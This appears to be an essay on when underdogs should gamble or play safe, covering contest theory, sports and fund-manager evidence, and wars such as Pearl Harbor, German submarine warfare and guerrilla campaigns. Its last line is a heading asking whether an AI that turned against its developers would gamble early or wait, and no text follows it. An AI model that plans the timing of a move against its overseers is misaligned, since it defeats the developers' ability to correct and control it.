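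Much of the benefit disappears if everyone else also takes more risk. If the whole field raised its standard deviation to 15, the score needed to win would rise to about 125, and the contestant who averages 105 would win only 9.5% of the time. That is less often than when everyone was cautious, because a better average is less of an advantage when everyone's scores vary more.

In an experiment reported in *Risk-taking in tournaments*, Schedlinsky, Sommer and Wöhrmann (2016) found that people took more risk when a smaller share of them could win. An employer who offers one large bonus instead of several smaller ones should therefore expect employees to take more risk.

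The number of rivals also affects effort. Ryvkin and Drugov, in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, show that this effect depends on the shape of the luck distribution, and that total effort can fall as competitors are added if extreme luck is common. Results that assume normally distributed luck may therefore not carry over to contests decided by a few huge successes.

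### Why a favorite shouldn't stand still

Normally distributed luck is symmetric, so it leaves out some useful gambles. In a model published in 2013, the economists Christian Seel and Philipp Strack let contestants choose almost any fair gamble. As Feng and Hobson (2016) describe it in *Gambling in Contests with Random Initial Law*, each contestant starts with the same amount, which moves up and down at random with no tendency to rise or fall. Anyone who reaches zero is out. Contestants can stop whenever they like, can't see how their rivals are doing, and win if they stop at the highest amount.

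Suppose two contestants in a fair game have 100 each. If one stops at 100, the other can keep gambling until it has either 101 or nothing, and it reaches 101 with probability 100/101, or about 99%. Unlike a Hail Mary, this gamble accepts a small chance of disaster in return for a nearly certain small gain. Extra variance makes no difference between equals when luck is symmetric, but it helps here because the gamble is lopsided.

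In equilibrium, each contestant's final amount is equally likely to be anything from zero to 200, twice the starting amount. A contestant can achieve this by drawing a random number between 0 and 100 and gambling until it is up or down by that much. A rival who stops at *x* then wins with probability *x*/200. Because this chance is proportional to *x*, a fair gamble between two amounts up to 200 gives the same average chance of winning as not gambling. Going above 200 is wasteful because 200 is already enough to win. Neither contestant can therefore improve on its 50% chance.

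A favorite can improve its chance of winning by gambling. Suppose it starts with 100 and the underdog with 50. If the favorite keeps its 100, the underdog can gamble until it has either 101 or nothing, and will win almost half the time. If the favorite instead gambles so that its final amount is uniform between zero and 200, the underdog's best chance is 50/200, or 25%. Gambling therefore halves the favorite's risk of losing. The underdog's best reply, which includes a 50% chance of going broke, keeps the favorite's chance of winning from exceeding 75%. Feng and Hobson (2018), in *Gambling in Contests with Regret*, similarly note that contestants with unequal starting amounts may have a positive probability of ending with zero.

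With more contestants, the results become much more uneven. Feng and Hobson's proof gives the probability that each of *n* equal contestants finishes at or below *x*, when all start with *x*₀:

(*x* / (*nx*₀))^(1/(*n* − 1)), for *x* up to *nx*₀

With ten contestants who each start with 100, about 77% finish with less than they started with, and half finish with less than 2, even though everyone is equally able and every gamble is fair. The winner can finish with as much as 1,000.

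Contestants take even more risk if they are penalized for missing a chance to win. Feng and Hobson study a contest that penalizes a loser who stopped too soon and could have won by continuing. If the penalty is as large as the prize, two contestants behave exactly as if there were three, aiming for up to three times their starting amount instead of twice. A fund manager who expects to be fired for selling a winning investment too early is in a similar position.

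A contestant that is probably behind should still play safe when enough of its possible rivals are doing even worse. In Feng and Hobson's 2016 model, each contestant privately starts with a random amount. If lower starting amounts are always more common than higher ones, then in equilibrium everyone stops immediately, including those who started badly. Suppose starting amounts follow an exponential distribution with an average of 100, and a contestant has drawn 50. If it stops, it beats a single rival 39% of the time. If it goes for double or nothing, it reaches 100 half the time and then wins 63% of the time, so its overall chance is only 32%. Gambling lowers its chance because it could lose to the many possible rivals with less than 50, whom it would beat by stopping.

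Contestants in Seel and Strack's model don't exert effort, but other models include it. Hvide's result suggests that people work less when they are free to gamble. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) finds that the reverse can happen if contestants can choose any fair gamble around their effort that keeps their output from falling below zero. They may then work harder and also earn more than in a contest without gambling. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) finds that when contestants choose both their effort and their gamble, an organizer who wants as much effort as possible should often give the whole prize to the winner. Whether gambling reduces effort therefore depends on which gambles are available as well as on how strong the contestants are.

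## Do real contestants take the risks the theory recommends?

In most sports that researchers have studied, contestants who are behind take more risk. It is harder to find out whether the extra risk helps them, because nobody can observe how the same contest would have ended if they had played it safe.

### Weightlifting and golf

Weightlifters must publicly announce the weight they will attempt, so their choice of risk is easy to observe. *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments* (Genakos and Pagliero, 2012) analyzes 41,550 attempts by 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. Each athlete gets three attempts at each of two lifts, and the final score is the sum of the best successful weight in each. A heavier attempt can add more to the score but is more likely to fail, so the paper uses the announced weight as its measure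 of risk. It compares each athlete's choices at different moments of the same competition, so differences in ability between athletes don't affect the comparison.

An athlete in sixth place announces a weight about 1.8 kg heavier than the same athlete would in first place, which is half the average increase from one attempt to the next. A simpler estimate that ignores how earlier attempts affect rank is about 0.9 kg. Below sixth place the extra risk shrinks, and athletes well outside the top ten announce about the same weight as the leader. Most of the rewards go to the three medalists, so an athlete far behind them has little to gain from a heavier bar.

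The largest differences between neighboring places are between first and second and between third and fourth. A leader has no place to gain, and an athlete in third has a medal to lose, while one in fourth does not. Athletes also respond to distance, announcing about 1.2 kg more when the rival above is close and the rival below is far away, and about 1.2 kg less in the reverse case.

These choices fit the theory, but the study doesn't test whether they lead to better final places. Each extra kilogram lowers the chance of a successful lift by about 1.2 percentage points, so the additional 1.8 kg lowers it by about two points. That small risk is worth taking for an athlete who needs the heavier lift to win a medal, but not for one who would finish in the same place with the lighter lift.

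Genakos and Pagliero also found that athletes near the top of the ranking fail more often. At the same weight, an athlete is at least 10 percentage points less likely to succeed in first place than in sixth, as large an effect as adding eight kilograms to the bar. This difference hardly changes when they account for the total weight an athlete has already attempted, so tiredness doesn't explain it. They suggest psychological pressure instead. Success rates are also about 13 points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, and 9 points lower among athletes who competed at both levels in the same year. However, they didn't measure pressure directly. If leaders do perform worse because they are leading, a lead is worth less than the Z rule implies, and a follower has less need to gamble.

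In match-play golf, two players compete to win more holes, so losing a hole badly is no worse than losing it narrowly. Suppose a golfer wins 15% of holes with cautious play, and wins 25% but loses 45% with aggressive play. If he is two holes down with two to play, he must win both to avoid losing the match. His chance of doing so is about 2% with cautious play and 6% with aggressive play, even though aggressive play loses more holes than it wins. Serkan Ozbeklik and Janet Kiholm Smith studied professional match-play tournaments and found that weaker players and players who were behind took more risks. Scores depend on luck and skill as well as the shots a player chose, so they measure risk less directly than an announced weight does.

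### Stock car racing

Bothner, Kang and Stuart (2007), in *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament*, used crashes to measure risk-taking in the Winston Cup, then the top series of the American stock car organization NASCAR, from 1990 to 2003. Drivers crashed more often when more lower-ranked rivals were close enough to overtake them in the standings. Rivals just above them had a smaller effect. The threat from below mattered most when the standings changed little from race to race. Bothner and colleagues think stable standings make drivers concentrate on the rivals nearest to them.

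In theory, a driver with five rivals just below him and one just above should take less risk, because a bad result could lose him five places and a good result could gain him only one. Drivers who take more risk when threatened this way may simply be trying harder. Economic models treat effort and risk as separate choices, but a racing driver who goes faster usually increases both.

Crashes are also a poor measure of how much risk one driver chose, because another driver is often involved. Henrich Greve, a management scholar, describes research on Formula One which found that drivers of similar age collide especially often if they have similar status or are high in the rankings near the end of the season. Some crashes may therefore come from conflict between two drivers rather than from a plan to take more risk. Wood, O’Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, found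 more accidents in NASCAR's season-ending playoff races than in other races. This shows that accidents rise with the stakes, but not that trailing drivers cause them.

### Basketball and soccer

Basketball data show both how much risk a team chooses, through the shots it takes, and the result of the game. Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, studied the 2007–08 National Basketball Association (NBA) season, measuring risk by the share of a team's shots that were three-pointers. Trailing teams took more threes. This was inefficient in the vast majority of cases, and it raised a team's chance of winning only when the deficit was rather large.

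This agrees with Skinner's threshold for switching to threes. With 45 possessions left, roughly half a game, his example team would need to be nearly 18 points down to switch. Goldman and Rao's *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?* similarly advises a trailing team to value variance more as time runs out. Trailing NBA teams seem to have been right to take more threes, but they did so at the wrong time. Because a small increase in threes does little harm, the losses that Grund and colleagues report suggest that teams shifted by too much or took poor shots.

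However, the share of threes a trailing team takes also depends on the defense. A leading team can guard the basket and leave its opponent only long shots, and the trailing team would then appear to be gambling when it was simply taking the shots available.

Men's and women's teams may respond differently to the end of a game. René Böheim, Christoph Freudenthaler and Mario Lackner compared the NBA with the women's league, the WNBA, in a study whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (2016). Men's teams took more risk near the end when a successful gamble could win the match, while women's teams took less. The gap widened as time ran out. When a loss would have eliminated a team from the tournament, the men's teams didn't increase their risk either.

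That last result is hard to reconcile with the Z rule. Elimination makes losing worse, but equally so whether a team played safe or took risks. Raising the stakes of the whole game therefore shouldn't change which strategy gives the best chance of winning it.

In soccer, a losing coach can take more risk by replacing a defensive player with an attacking one. Grund and Gürtler's *An Empirical Study on Risk Taking in Tournaments* (2005) found that losing professional teams were more likely to make such substitutions, but that the added risk didn't help them. *Leading effect, risk taking and sabotage in two stage tournaments*, which used another natural experiment with professional teams, found that teams behind after the first stage didn't take the extra risk in the second that the theory predicts.

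A favorite that falls behind can often be patient. But favorites in the top German and English football leagues take too much risk when a match is going worse than expected, according to research reported in Warwick Business School's *Football managers aren't such tactical geniuses after all*.

### Why losing gamblers may have gambled correctly

Most teams that gamble are already losing when they do, so their higher loss rate compared with teams that don't gamble doesn't show that gambling was a mistake.

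Skinner's underdog shows how misleading the raw comparison can be. It wins about 24% of the time when the score is level and it rightly shoots twos, and about 3.3% when it is losing by ten late in the game and rightly shoots threes. A researcher who compared these groups would find that teams shooting twos won about seven times as often, although every team had chosen correctly. The useful comparison is between the 3.3% and the 2.9% that the trailing team would have achieved by shooting twos.

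Researchers can get closer to this by comparing teams with the same score and time left. Some bias remains, because coaches know things the data don't include. A coach may gamble because his best player is injured or exhausted, which makes gambling look worse than it is. A team may also take more threes on a night when its players are shooting well, which makes gambling look better than it is.

Even without bias, a small benefit is difficult to detect. To have an 80% chance of telling 3.3% from 2.9% at the usual significance level, a researcher would need about 30,000 games of each kind. An NBA regular season has 1,230. A study that finds no benefit from gambling, like the one on soccer substitutions, may therefore have missed a small one. Evidence that gambling does harm, such as Grund and colleagues' finding, is more informative if the comparison accounts well enough for the position each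 team was in.

### The dispute over mutual funds

Mutual funds compete in a kind of annual tournament. Investors tend to put their money into the funds at the top of the year's rankings, and fund companies earn fees on the money they manage. A manager who is behind in the middle of the year might therefore buy riskier shares to try to catch up. In 1996 Keith Brown, Van Harlow and Laura Starks reported that, among 334 growth-oriented funds between 1976 and 1991, those losing at mid-year increased their volatility (the standard deviation of their returns) more than those winning.

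Jeffrey Busse challenged the result in 2001, using daily returns instead of monthly ones, and found that losers did not raise their risk more than winners did. He attributed the earlier finding to a bias in risk estimates based on monthly returns. A fund's returns on successive days are slightly correlated, which changes how much its monthly returns vary even if the manager holds equally risky shares throughout.

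Daily data also give much more precise estimates of risk. If returns are independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation calculated from six monthly returns is typically off by about 30%, while one calculated from six months of daily returns is off by about 6%. The larger error in monthly data makes it hard to tell whether any one manager has changed strategy.

Later work suggests that the answer may depend on whether managers are more concerned about their jobs or their pay. In a 2009 article, Alexander Kempf, Stefan Ruenzi and Tanja Thiele found that losing managers took less risk than winning ones in years when they were in greater danger of being fired, and more in years when their jobs were fairly safe and pay mattered more. A study that combines both kinds of year could find no average effect even though managers respond strongly to their incentives.

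Comparing early winners with early losers may also be the wrong test. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (Chen, Hughson and Stoughton, 2024) models a contest with several periods and many competitors. Every manager begins by taking the maximum risk, and exceptions appear in the final period. This resembles the earlier result for large fields, in which even a good contestant is usually behind the score needed to win. If real managers behave this way, the tournament could lead early winners and early losers to take equally large risks, and a researcher looking for a difference between them would wrongly conclude that the tournament had no effect. This is a theoretical result, so it doesn't settle the factual dispute.

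### Saving effort for the final

In a knockout tournament, contestants also decide how much effort to spend in each round. Harbaugh and Klumpp, in *Early Round Upsets and Championship Blowouts*, study a tournament with two favorites and two underdogs, in which each semifinal pairs one of each. Every contestant has one unit of effort to divide between the semifinal and the final, and only winning the final brings a reward. If the favorite is *g* times as able and spends effort *s* while the underdog spends *w*, the favorite wins the match with probability

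*gs* / (*gs* + *w*)

A favorite has a weak opponent in the semifinal and may meet a strong one in the final, so it has a reason to save effort. An underdog faces a strong opponent first and may get an easier one later, so it has less reason to hold back. When *g* is 4, favorites spend about 40% of their effort in the semifinal and underdogs about 53%. The table compares this with a tournament in which everyone spends the same effort in each match.

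| | Equal effort | Effort saved for the final |
|---|---|---|
| **Favorite wins its semifinal** | 80% | 75% |
| **Favorite beats an underdog in the final** | 80% | 84% |
| **One of the favorites wins the tournament** | 90% | 88% |

When contestants can save effort for the final, upsets become more common in the semifinals, and the final becomes more one-sided if an underdog reaches it. Saving effort makes sense for each favorite, but together the favorites win the tournament slightly less often than they would if nobody could save effort. This result assumes that unused effort is worthless. In a 1986 model by Sherwin Rosen, unused effort has value, and the favorite tries harder than the underdog in the semifinal because it has a better chance of winning the final.

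Harbaugh and Klumpp tested their model on American college basketball. In 1969 the organizers of the national men's tournament added a rest day between the regional semifinals and finals, which had been played on consecutive days. Teams then had less need to save energy for the final, so favorites should have won their semifinals by more. Using up to 249 semifinals from 1952 to 1985, Harbaugh and Klumpp estimate that the rest day increased the favorite's margin by about five points. The estimates range from 4.4 to 7.8, depending on the years included and the statistical method.

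The evidence for this effect is suggestive but weak. In the ordinary regressions that account for team rankings, luck alone would produce an effect this large about one time in ten, although methods that give less weight to extreme results give stronger support. Semifinal upsets fell from 13 in the five years before the change to eight in the five years after it, as the model predicts, but they rose from 28 in the 17 years before to 39 in the 17 years after. Harbaugh and Klumpp attribute the later rise to a long-term trend toward more evenly matched teams. The rest day began everywhere in the same year, so anything else that changed around 1969 could have affected the margins.

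Professional darts gives mixed support to the model. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (Brox and Goller, 2024) analyzed 4,776 matches from 2010 to 2020. Darts players don't interfere with each other's throws, and tournaments draw many of the pairings at random, so differences in performance are easier to interpret than in basketball. Favorites performed worse when their next opponent was likely to be stronger, which fits the idea that they hold back, but underdogs' performance didn't change.

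But Brox and Goller also found that underdogs played worse, and favorites slightly better, as the gap in ability grew. The favorite therefore won more often than the difference in ability alone would predict. The underdogs seem to have become discouraged. Brox and Goller suggest that the favorites may have played worse in closer matches because of pressure, as weightlifters seem to do when they lead, or because they feared the regret of losing to a much weaker player.

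### Why coaches gamble too little

American football coaches have often avoided gambles that would have improved their results on average. A team has four attempts, called downs, to advance the ball ten yards. On fourth down it can "go for it" by trying to gain the remaining yards, or it can kick the ball, either to score three points or to send it far down the field. If it goes for it and fails, the opponent gets the ball at that spot.

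In a 2006 study, the economist David Romer estimated how many points a team could expect from having the ball at each position on the field. He used only first quarters of National Football League (NFL) games from 1998 to 2000. That early in a game, maximizing expected points is close to maximizing the chance of winning, so the score should have little effect on the best decision. When his estimates favored going for it on fourth down, teams still kicked about nine times out of ten.

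The coaches Romer studied were therefore choosing the option that was worse on average, which is a different mistake from an underdog's failure to accept a lower average score in exchange for more variance. NFL teams have gone for it on fourth down much more often since about 2018, as more of them have used statistical models to decide.

Coaches also respond to rivalry, which shouldn't affect the decision. *Going for it on fourth down* (2018) found in NFL play-by-play data that teams take more risks against rivals than against other opponents. In a laboratory experiment, competing face-to-face with a rival increased people's physical arousal and made them focus more on gains, and both effects led them to take more risk. Rivalry can thus offset some of a coach's caution.

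Contestants may gamble too little because of sudden-death aversion, the tendency to avoid an option that could bring immediate defeat even when it offers the best chance of winning. Suppose a basketball team is two points down with time for one shot. A two-pointer goes in 50% of the time but only ties the game, so if overtime is even, the team wins 25% of the time. A three-pointer goes in 35% of the time and wins at once. An underdog that would win overtime only 40% of the time has even more reason to shoot the three, because the two-pointer gives it a 20% chance of winning.

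Jesse Walker, Jane Risen, Thomas Gilovich and Richard Thaler reported in 2018 that NBA teams in this position often try to tie, and that NFL teams often kick for a tie late in a game when they could try to win. People in their experiments showed the same reluctance in a military decision. The researchers think that people concentrate on the immediate danger and neglect the later one they would still have to survive if they chose the slower option. The men's basketball teams that stopped taking extra risk when they faced elimination may have had the same aversion.

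A coach can also have good personal reasons for avoiding a gamble that would help his team. Suppose a gamble raises the chance of winning from 30% to 34%. The team still loses 66% of the time, and people may then blame the coach. If the blame hurts him more than about 6% as much as a win benefits him, he is better off not gambling. Economists call this motive a career concern. Chicago Booth's *Why We Avoid ‘Sudden Death’ Situations* reports that Asness and Brown think it explains why hockey coaches wait so long to pull the goalie. A coach who pulls early and wins looks lucky rather than skilled, and in their words "losing ugly can be career suicide." They see the same problem among investment managers, who face sharper criticism for losses on unconventional investments.

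Career concerns should matter most when a gamble is easy to notice and one person is clearly responsible for it. That may be why hockey and football coaches have gambled too little while trailing basketball teams have shot too many threes. Everyone notices when a coach pulls the goalie, but a missed three-pointer looks like an ordinary shot, and the player usually decides to shoot. People who risk no blame can gamble far too much. In the most competitive laboratory tournament in Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015), *No guts, no glory*, the best strategy was to take no risk, but fewer than 10% of participants followed it in the first rounds.

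## Why do weaker sides in wars sometimes gamble and sometimes avoid battle?

The rule that an underdog gains from a shorter contest seems to fail in war. Some weaker countries have followed it by staking almost everything on an early attack, but guerrilla forces, which are usually much weaker than the armies they fight, try to make wars last for years.

### Two gambles against a long war

Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders expected Japan to grow weaker if they waited. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and it bought most of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops entered southern Indochina in July 1941, the US government cut off the supply. Japan's oil reserves would last less than two years of war, and American mills made more than ten times as much steel as Japanese ones. Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, compared Japan to a patient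 who would slowly decline without an operation but might be saved by a very dangerous one. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned the prime minister that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow.

Japan's planners meant to disable the US Pacific fleet, seize the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies and fortify a ring of islands, so that the Americans would settle rather than accept the losses of retaking them. They didn't expect to conquer the United States. The political scientist Ivan Arreguín-Toft calls this a limited-aims strategy, in which a country attacks first but for defensive purposes. In *How the Weak Win Wars* (2001), he notes that weaker countries use it most often when they start wars against stronger ones.

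The war began well for Japan, which sank or damaged eight battleships at Pearl Harbor and took the oil fields within months. But no American aircraft carriers were in port, and Japan lost four of its own carriers at Midway in June 1942. The attack also undermined the rest of the plan, which depended on American reluctance to fight a long war. Only one member of Congress voted against declaring war on Japan.

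Germany made a similar choice in January 1917, when it decided that its submarines would sink any ship near Britain without warning, including neutral ships. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) reconstructs the decision from the planners' own words. By the end of 1916, German politicians and generals agreed that the country couldn't hold out much longer. An Austro-Hungarian diplomat reported that they saw no prospect of success for Germany and its allies if the war continued after 1917. The navy promised that submarines would weaken Britain enough to make it negotiate before American help could arrive.

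The planners knew the danger. The chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing game. When the army and navy chiefs met on 8 January to agree their position, Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg said, "We count upon war with America and have taken all precautions." The chancellor asked where Germany would stand if the admirals were wrong. In reply, the naval staff asked where he expected to stand in the autumn if the submarines stayed idle and Germany had to beg for peace. Hindenburg's remark dates from the time, but some of the other evidence comes from memoirs that the participants published after the defeat, when they had reason to present the decision as unavoidable.

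The campaign began on 1 February 1917, and the United States entered the war in April. The German naval staff had calculated that Britain would have to make peace if it lost 600,000 tons of shipping a month for five months. Submarines sank slightly more than that on average from February to June, but the gamble failed. Britain kept fighting and cut its losses by sending ships in convoys.

In March 1918 General Erich Ludendorff, who effectively directed the German war effort, gambled again. Russia's exit from the war let him move troops to France, and he attacked before the Americans could arrive in strength. His armies advanced up to 40 miles, farther than either side had managed on that front in years, but failed to split the British from the French. Germany couldn't replace the men it lost and signed an armistice in November.

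### Leaders with little more to lose

These gambles may have been better for the leaders who chose them than for their countries. Suppose a leader will certainly fall from power if he settles now and gives up one province. If he fights on, he has a 20% chance of losing nothing and staying in power, and an 80% chance of losing five provinces. The country's expected loss is one province if he settles and four if he fights on. But fighting on raises his chance of staying in power from zero to 20%, so he does. This is gambling for resurrection, a term people also use for nearly bankrupt banks that make reckless loans.

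The leader should stop only if a larger defeat would hurt him much more than a small one. Let *D* be the extra harm, such as prison or exile, as a fraction of what office is worth to him. He does better by fighting on if 0.2 is greater than 0.8*D*, so he gambles unless *D* is at least a quarter.

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, treat decisions about war as a principal-agent problem, in which one person acts for others who can't fully check what he does. A head of state usually knows much more than the citizens about a foreign intervention. Citizens can't observe whether a war was a reasonable risk, so they judge by the result and remove leaders who lose. That threat discourages adventurous leaders from starting bad wars, but it also gives a leader who is already losing a reason to keep fighting.

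Goemans and Fey show that leaders can gamble in this way even when nothing is hidden. In their model, a leader stays in office if more than half of *n* people support him. Each does so with a probability *s* that rises with the country's share of whatever the war is about. For large *n*, the Z of his political survival is

Z = √*n* (*s* − 0.5) / √(*s*(1 − *s*))

With 200 supporters, he survives about 8% of the time if *s* is 0.45 and about 92% if it is 0.55. If *s* equals the country's share and he expects a share of 0.3, he is almost certain to fall. A gamble with the same average, which yields 0.57 about 53% of the time and nothing otherwise, raises his chance of survival to about 51%. Like a gambler who bets boldly against unfavorable odds, he needs to reach a target, and missing it by a lot is no worse for him than missing it by a little.

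The other side could offer terms good enough to prevent the gamble. Goemans and Fey prove that it will do so when the losing leader's supporters would accept a smaller share than the winning leader's supporters require. If the losing leader needs the larger share, no settlement can keep both leaders in office, and the loser gambles.

They argue that Germany's leaders needed the larger share in 1917. The Socialists had become the largest party in the German parliament before the war, and the ruling elite refused to reward workers with political reform. It planned to reward them with conquered land instead, and to make the enemy pay for the war rather than raise taxes. The British government could offer its workers more political power, and in 1918 it more than doubled the number of people who could vote. British ministers knew in December 1916 that a submarine campaign was likely, but still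 demanded terms they knew Germany would reject.

In his 2000 book *War and Punishment*, Goemans examined which leaders prolong losing wars. Highly repressive dictators can often survive a modest defeat, and democratic leaders usually lose only their office. Leaders between these extremes, who exclude much of the population from power but can't fully suppress it, risk exile, prison or death even after a modest defeat. A much worse defeat would leave them little worse off, and Goemans found that these leaders tend to fight on. Imperial Germany was one of his main examples.

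The German case also has a simpler explanation. If Germany was going to lose heavily anyway, a gamble could have been right for the country as well as for its rulers. These interests clearly conflicted only if Germany could have had peace on modest terms and its rulers rejected it to save themselves, and the British terms of December 1916 were not modest. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that they deliberately chose an important case and that it can't replace a test on many wars. Japan, however, had a safer option. Its leaders could have withdrawn from China to get the oil back, but they ruled that out.

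### Why guerrillas prolong wars

China had helped to put Japan in this position by denying it a quick victory. In 1938 lectures published as *On Protracted War*, the Chinese Communist leader Mao Zedong argued that Japan was stronger but short of soldiers, resources and foreign support, while China was weak but vast. He thought China would not be conquered but could not win soon. He expected it to retreat at first, then wear down an overstretched enemy during a long stalemate, and counterattack once the balance had shifted.

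Mao wanted a long war made up of short battles. He wrote that his forces should fight outnumbered ten to one in the war as a whole but outnumber the enemy ten to one in each battle. Guerrillas can do this because they choose where to fight. Arreguín-Toft quotes Mao's advice that they should withdraw when a stronger enemy advances, harass him when he stops and strike when he is tired. Rebels also tend to change methods as their position changes. To explain why many start as guerrillas and later fight in the open, the political scientist Qiu models a group that repeatedly bargains with a government and chooses each time whether to fight as guerrillas or conventionally.

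This explains how guerrillas survive, but not why a much stronger power gives up. *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (Mack, 1975) attributes that to unequal stakes. The war is total for the insurgents, whose country is occupied, but limited for the foreign power, whose homeland they can't invade. The foreign power must therefore weigh the war against other uses of its money and soldiers. Even in 1968, when American troop numbers in Vietnam peaked, they were less than a quarter of one percent of the American population, by Mack's figures.

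The insurgents aim to turn the foreign power's military burdens into political ones. An occupying army must either spread out to hold territory and be weak everywhere, or concentrate and leave other areas unguarded. The foreign power can escape this dilemma by sending more troops, but that raises taxes and casualties and strengthens opposition at home. Mack quotes Henry Kissinger, who wrote in 1969 that "the guerrilla wins if he does not lose."

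Algeria is Mack's main example of a military victory that didn't decide a war. French paratroopers destroyed the rebel network in Algiers, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. But the soldiers had used torture, which helped turn opinion in France against the war, and France gave up Algeria within about four years. Mack's argument applies best to wars against a foreign power, because a government fighting rebels in its own capital has as much at stake as they do.

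### What 197 wars show

Arreguín-Toft objects that large countries often care intensely about small wars, and that unequal stakes can't explain why some of these wars end quickly and others drag on. He also points out that weak sides have won more often over time, which Mack's theory doesn't explain if the gap in power stays the same.

To test a different explanation, he compiled a list of 197 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was much more powerful. He multiplied each side's population by the size of its armed forces, halved the result for the stronger side because it usually had commitments elsewhere, and kept wars in which the ratio was still at least five to one. In Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was about 53 to one. The weaker side won nearly 30% of these wars. The stronger side failed to win about one in eight of the wars that began before 1850 and about half of those that began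 in 1950 or later.

His explanation is that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies meet. A direct strategy tries to destroy the enemy's armed forces. An indirect strategy tries to break the enemy's will, through guerrilla warfare on the weaker side or through what he calls barbarism on the stronger side, which mostly means violence against civilians. When both sides use the same approach, nothing offsets the difference in power, and the stronger side should win quickly. When the approaches differ, the weaker side can evade or absorb the enemy's strength, the war lasts longer, and the stronger side may tire of it. The data agree with him on average:

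| | Wars the stronger side failed to win | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| **Same approach** | 24% | 2.7 years |
| **Opposite approaches** | 63% | 4.9 years |

The second row is based on only 22 wars. The stronger side won eight of them, and the other 14 include any that ended in stalemate or were still going on, because Arreguín-Toft counts those as failures for the stronger side.

Some of the coding is also doubtful. He writes that he classified the American war in Vietnam as a clash of opposite approaches, but he lists it as a case of the same approach. He also lists the French wars in Indochina and Algeria and the Soviet war in Afghanistan as same-approach cases, although all three are famous guerrilla wars that the stronger side failed to win. Moving these four wars to the opposite-approach row would strengthen his result, since the stronger side would then have failed in 18 of the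 26 wars in that row. But these cases show how much depends on the judgment of someone who already knows who won. Some of his rules also build the outcome into the coding. He counts a bombing campaign as barbarism if it continued to kill civilians after damage reports cast doubt on whether it was working, so a campaign is more likely to get that label if it fails. When strategies changed during a war, he used the final combination, which depended on how the war had gone.

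The theory also explains little of the rise in the stronger side's failure rate, which is the trend Arreguín-Toft set out to explain. Opposite approaches rose from 6% of conflicts in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22% after 1950. At the failure rates in the table, that change would have raised the stronger side's failure rate by about six percentage points. The actual rise was about 40 points, so most of it must have come from something else, such as the growth of nationalism or the spread of modern small arms, both of which he mentions.

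### Long wars with few battles

A war can last for many years and still contain very few events that could destroy the weaker side. The number of events in the formula is therefore the number of chances to win or lose, not the length of the war in months. Guerrillas can go further than a basketball underdog that stalls, because they can spend years refusing battles they would probably lose.

Suppose that each year a foreign power has a 5% chance of destroying an insurgent force and a 15% chance of giving up, and the war otherwise continues. The insurgents then win 15 of every 20 wars, or 75%, and the average war lasts five years. If they also accept pitched battles that raise their yearly risk of destruction to 30%, they win only a third of the time, and the average war lasts just over two years. If the foreign power will never give up, the insurgents eventually lose however well they avoid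 battle.

The weaker army can be the favorite in a test of endurance. Each side should seek more of the contests in which it has an edge and avoid the others. For guerrillas, this means many small raids and as many years of war as the enemy's voters or generals will tolerate. For their opponents, it means forcing large battles or reducing the war's burden enough to keep fighting.

This also suggests that a weaker side should gamble when it can't hide and waiting would hurt it. Guerrilla war needs a place to hide and a population willing to help, and it leaves farms, towns and families in the enemy's hands. After its defeat at Sedan in 1870, France considered a guerrilla war against the Germans but surrendered when it faced the loss of Paris. Germany in 1917 and Japan in 1941 depended on factories, ships and imported supplies, which they couldn't hide. Their positions were getting worse, and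 their enemies could wait. Their leaders had to choose between a gamble, a slow defeat and a settlement they hated.

Even a weaker side that avoids battle for years can lose if the stronger side attacks what allows it to do so. In the Caucasus from 1830 to 1859, Muslim fighters ambushed Russian columns from the forests of Chechnya and retreated to mountain fortresses. The Russians won by cutting down thousands of trees and bringing up heavy artillery to destroy the fortresses. When the British captured a Boer capital in South Africa in 1900, the remaining Boer commanders turned to guerrilla war, partly because they trusted the British to treat civilians decently. The British defeated them by putting civilians in camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died.

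The Tet offensive of 1968 is harder to explain, because it was the kind of fight that the weaker side should have avoided. By then the North Vietnamese had learned that American firepower would destroy their larger units in almost any pitched battle. They and their southern allies still attacked cities and bases across South Vietnam, hoping to set off a popular uprising. The uprising didn't happen, and the attackers suffered enormous losses. Yet Mack calls the offensive the turning point of the war, because President Lyndon Johnson decided not to run again and, for the first time, Washington refused the army's request for more troops.

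The attackers at Tet had planned for an uprising, so calling it a political contest in which they had the edge means reclassifying the battle after its effects were known. Reclassifying battles this way can make the rule fit every war. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, supports the rule better, because the weaker side chose a battle in which it had the local advantage. Mack notes that only 3% of the French forces in Indochina took part, but the defeat destroyed the French government's ability to continue the war.

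It's also hard to tell from the result whether a weaker side chose well, because a gamble that failed may still have been the right choice, as with pulling the goalie. Germany's estimate of its chances in a long war turned out to be too pessimistic, because the Russian tsar fell in March 1917, two months after the submarine decision, and Russia was soon out of the war. The planners couldn't have counted on that.

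Records of wars have a bias in the other direction. Arreguín-Toft includes only conflicts that averaged at least 1,000 battle deaths a year, which leaves out uprisings that the authorities crushed in a week. Someone deciding whether to start a guerrilla war would therefore be wrong to take 30%, or even 63%, as the chance of success. Single cases can mislead too. In *Explaining outcomes of asymmetric conflicts revisited*, Disi Pavlic (2017) tests Arreguín-Toft's theory on the Arauco War in Chile, which he dates from 1536 to 1883 and which the weaker side won. He notes that the weaker side lost most wars of European colonization.

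## If an AI turned against its developers, would it gamble early or wait?

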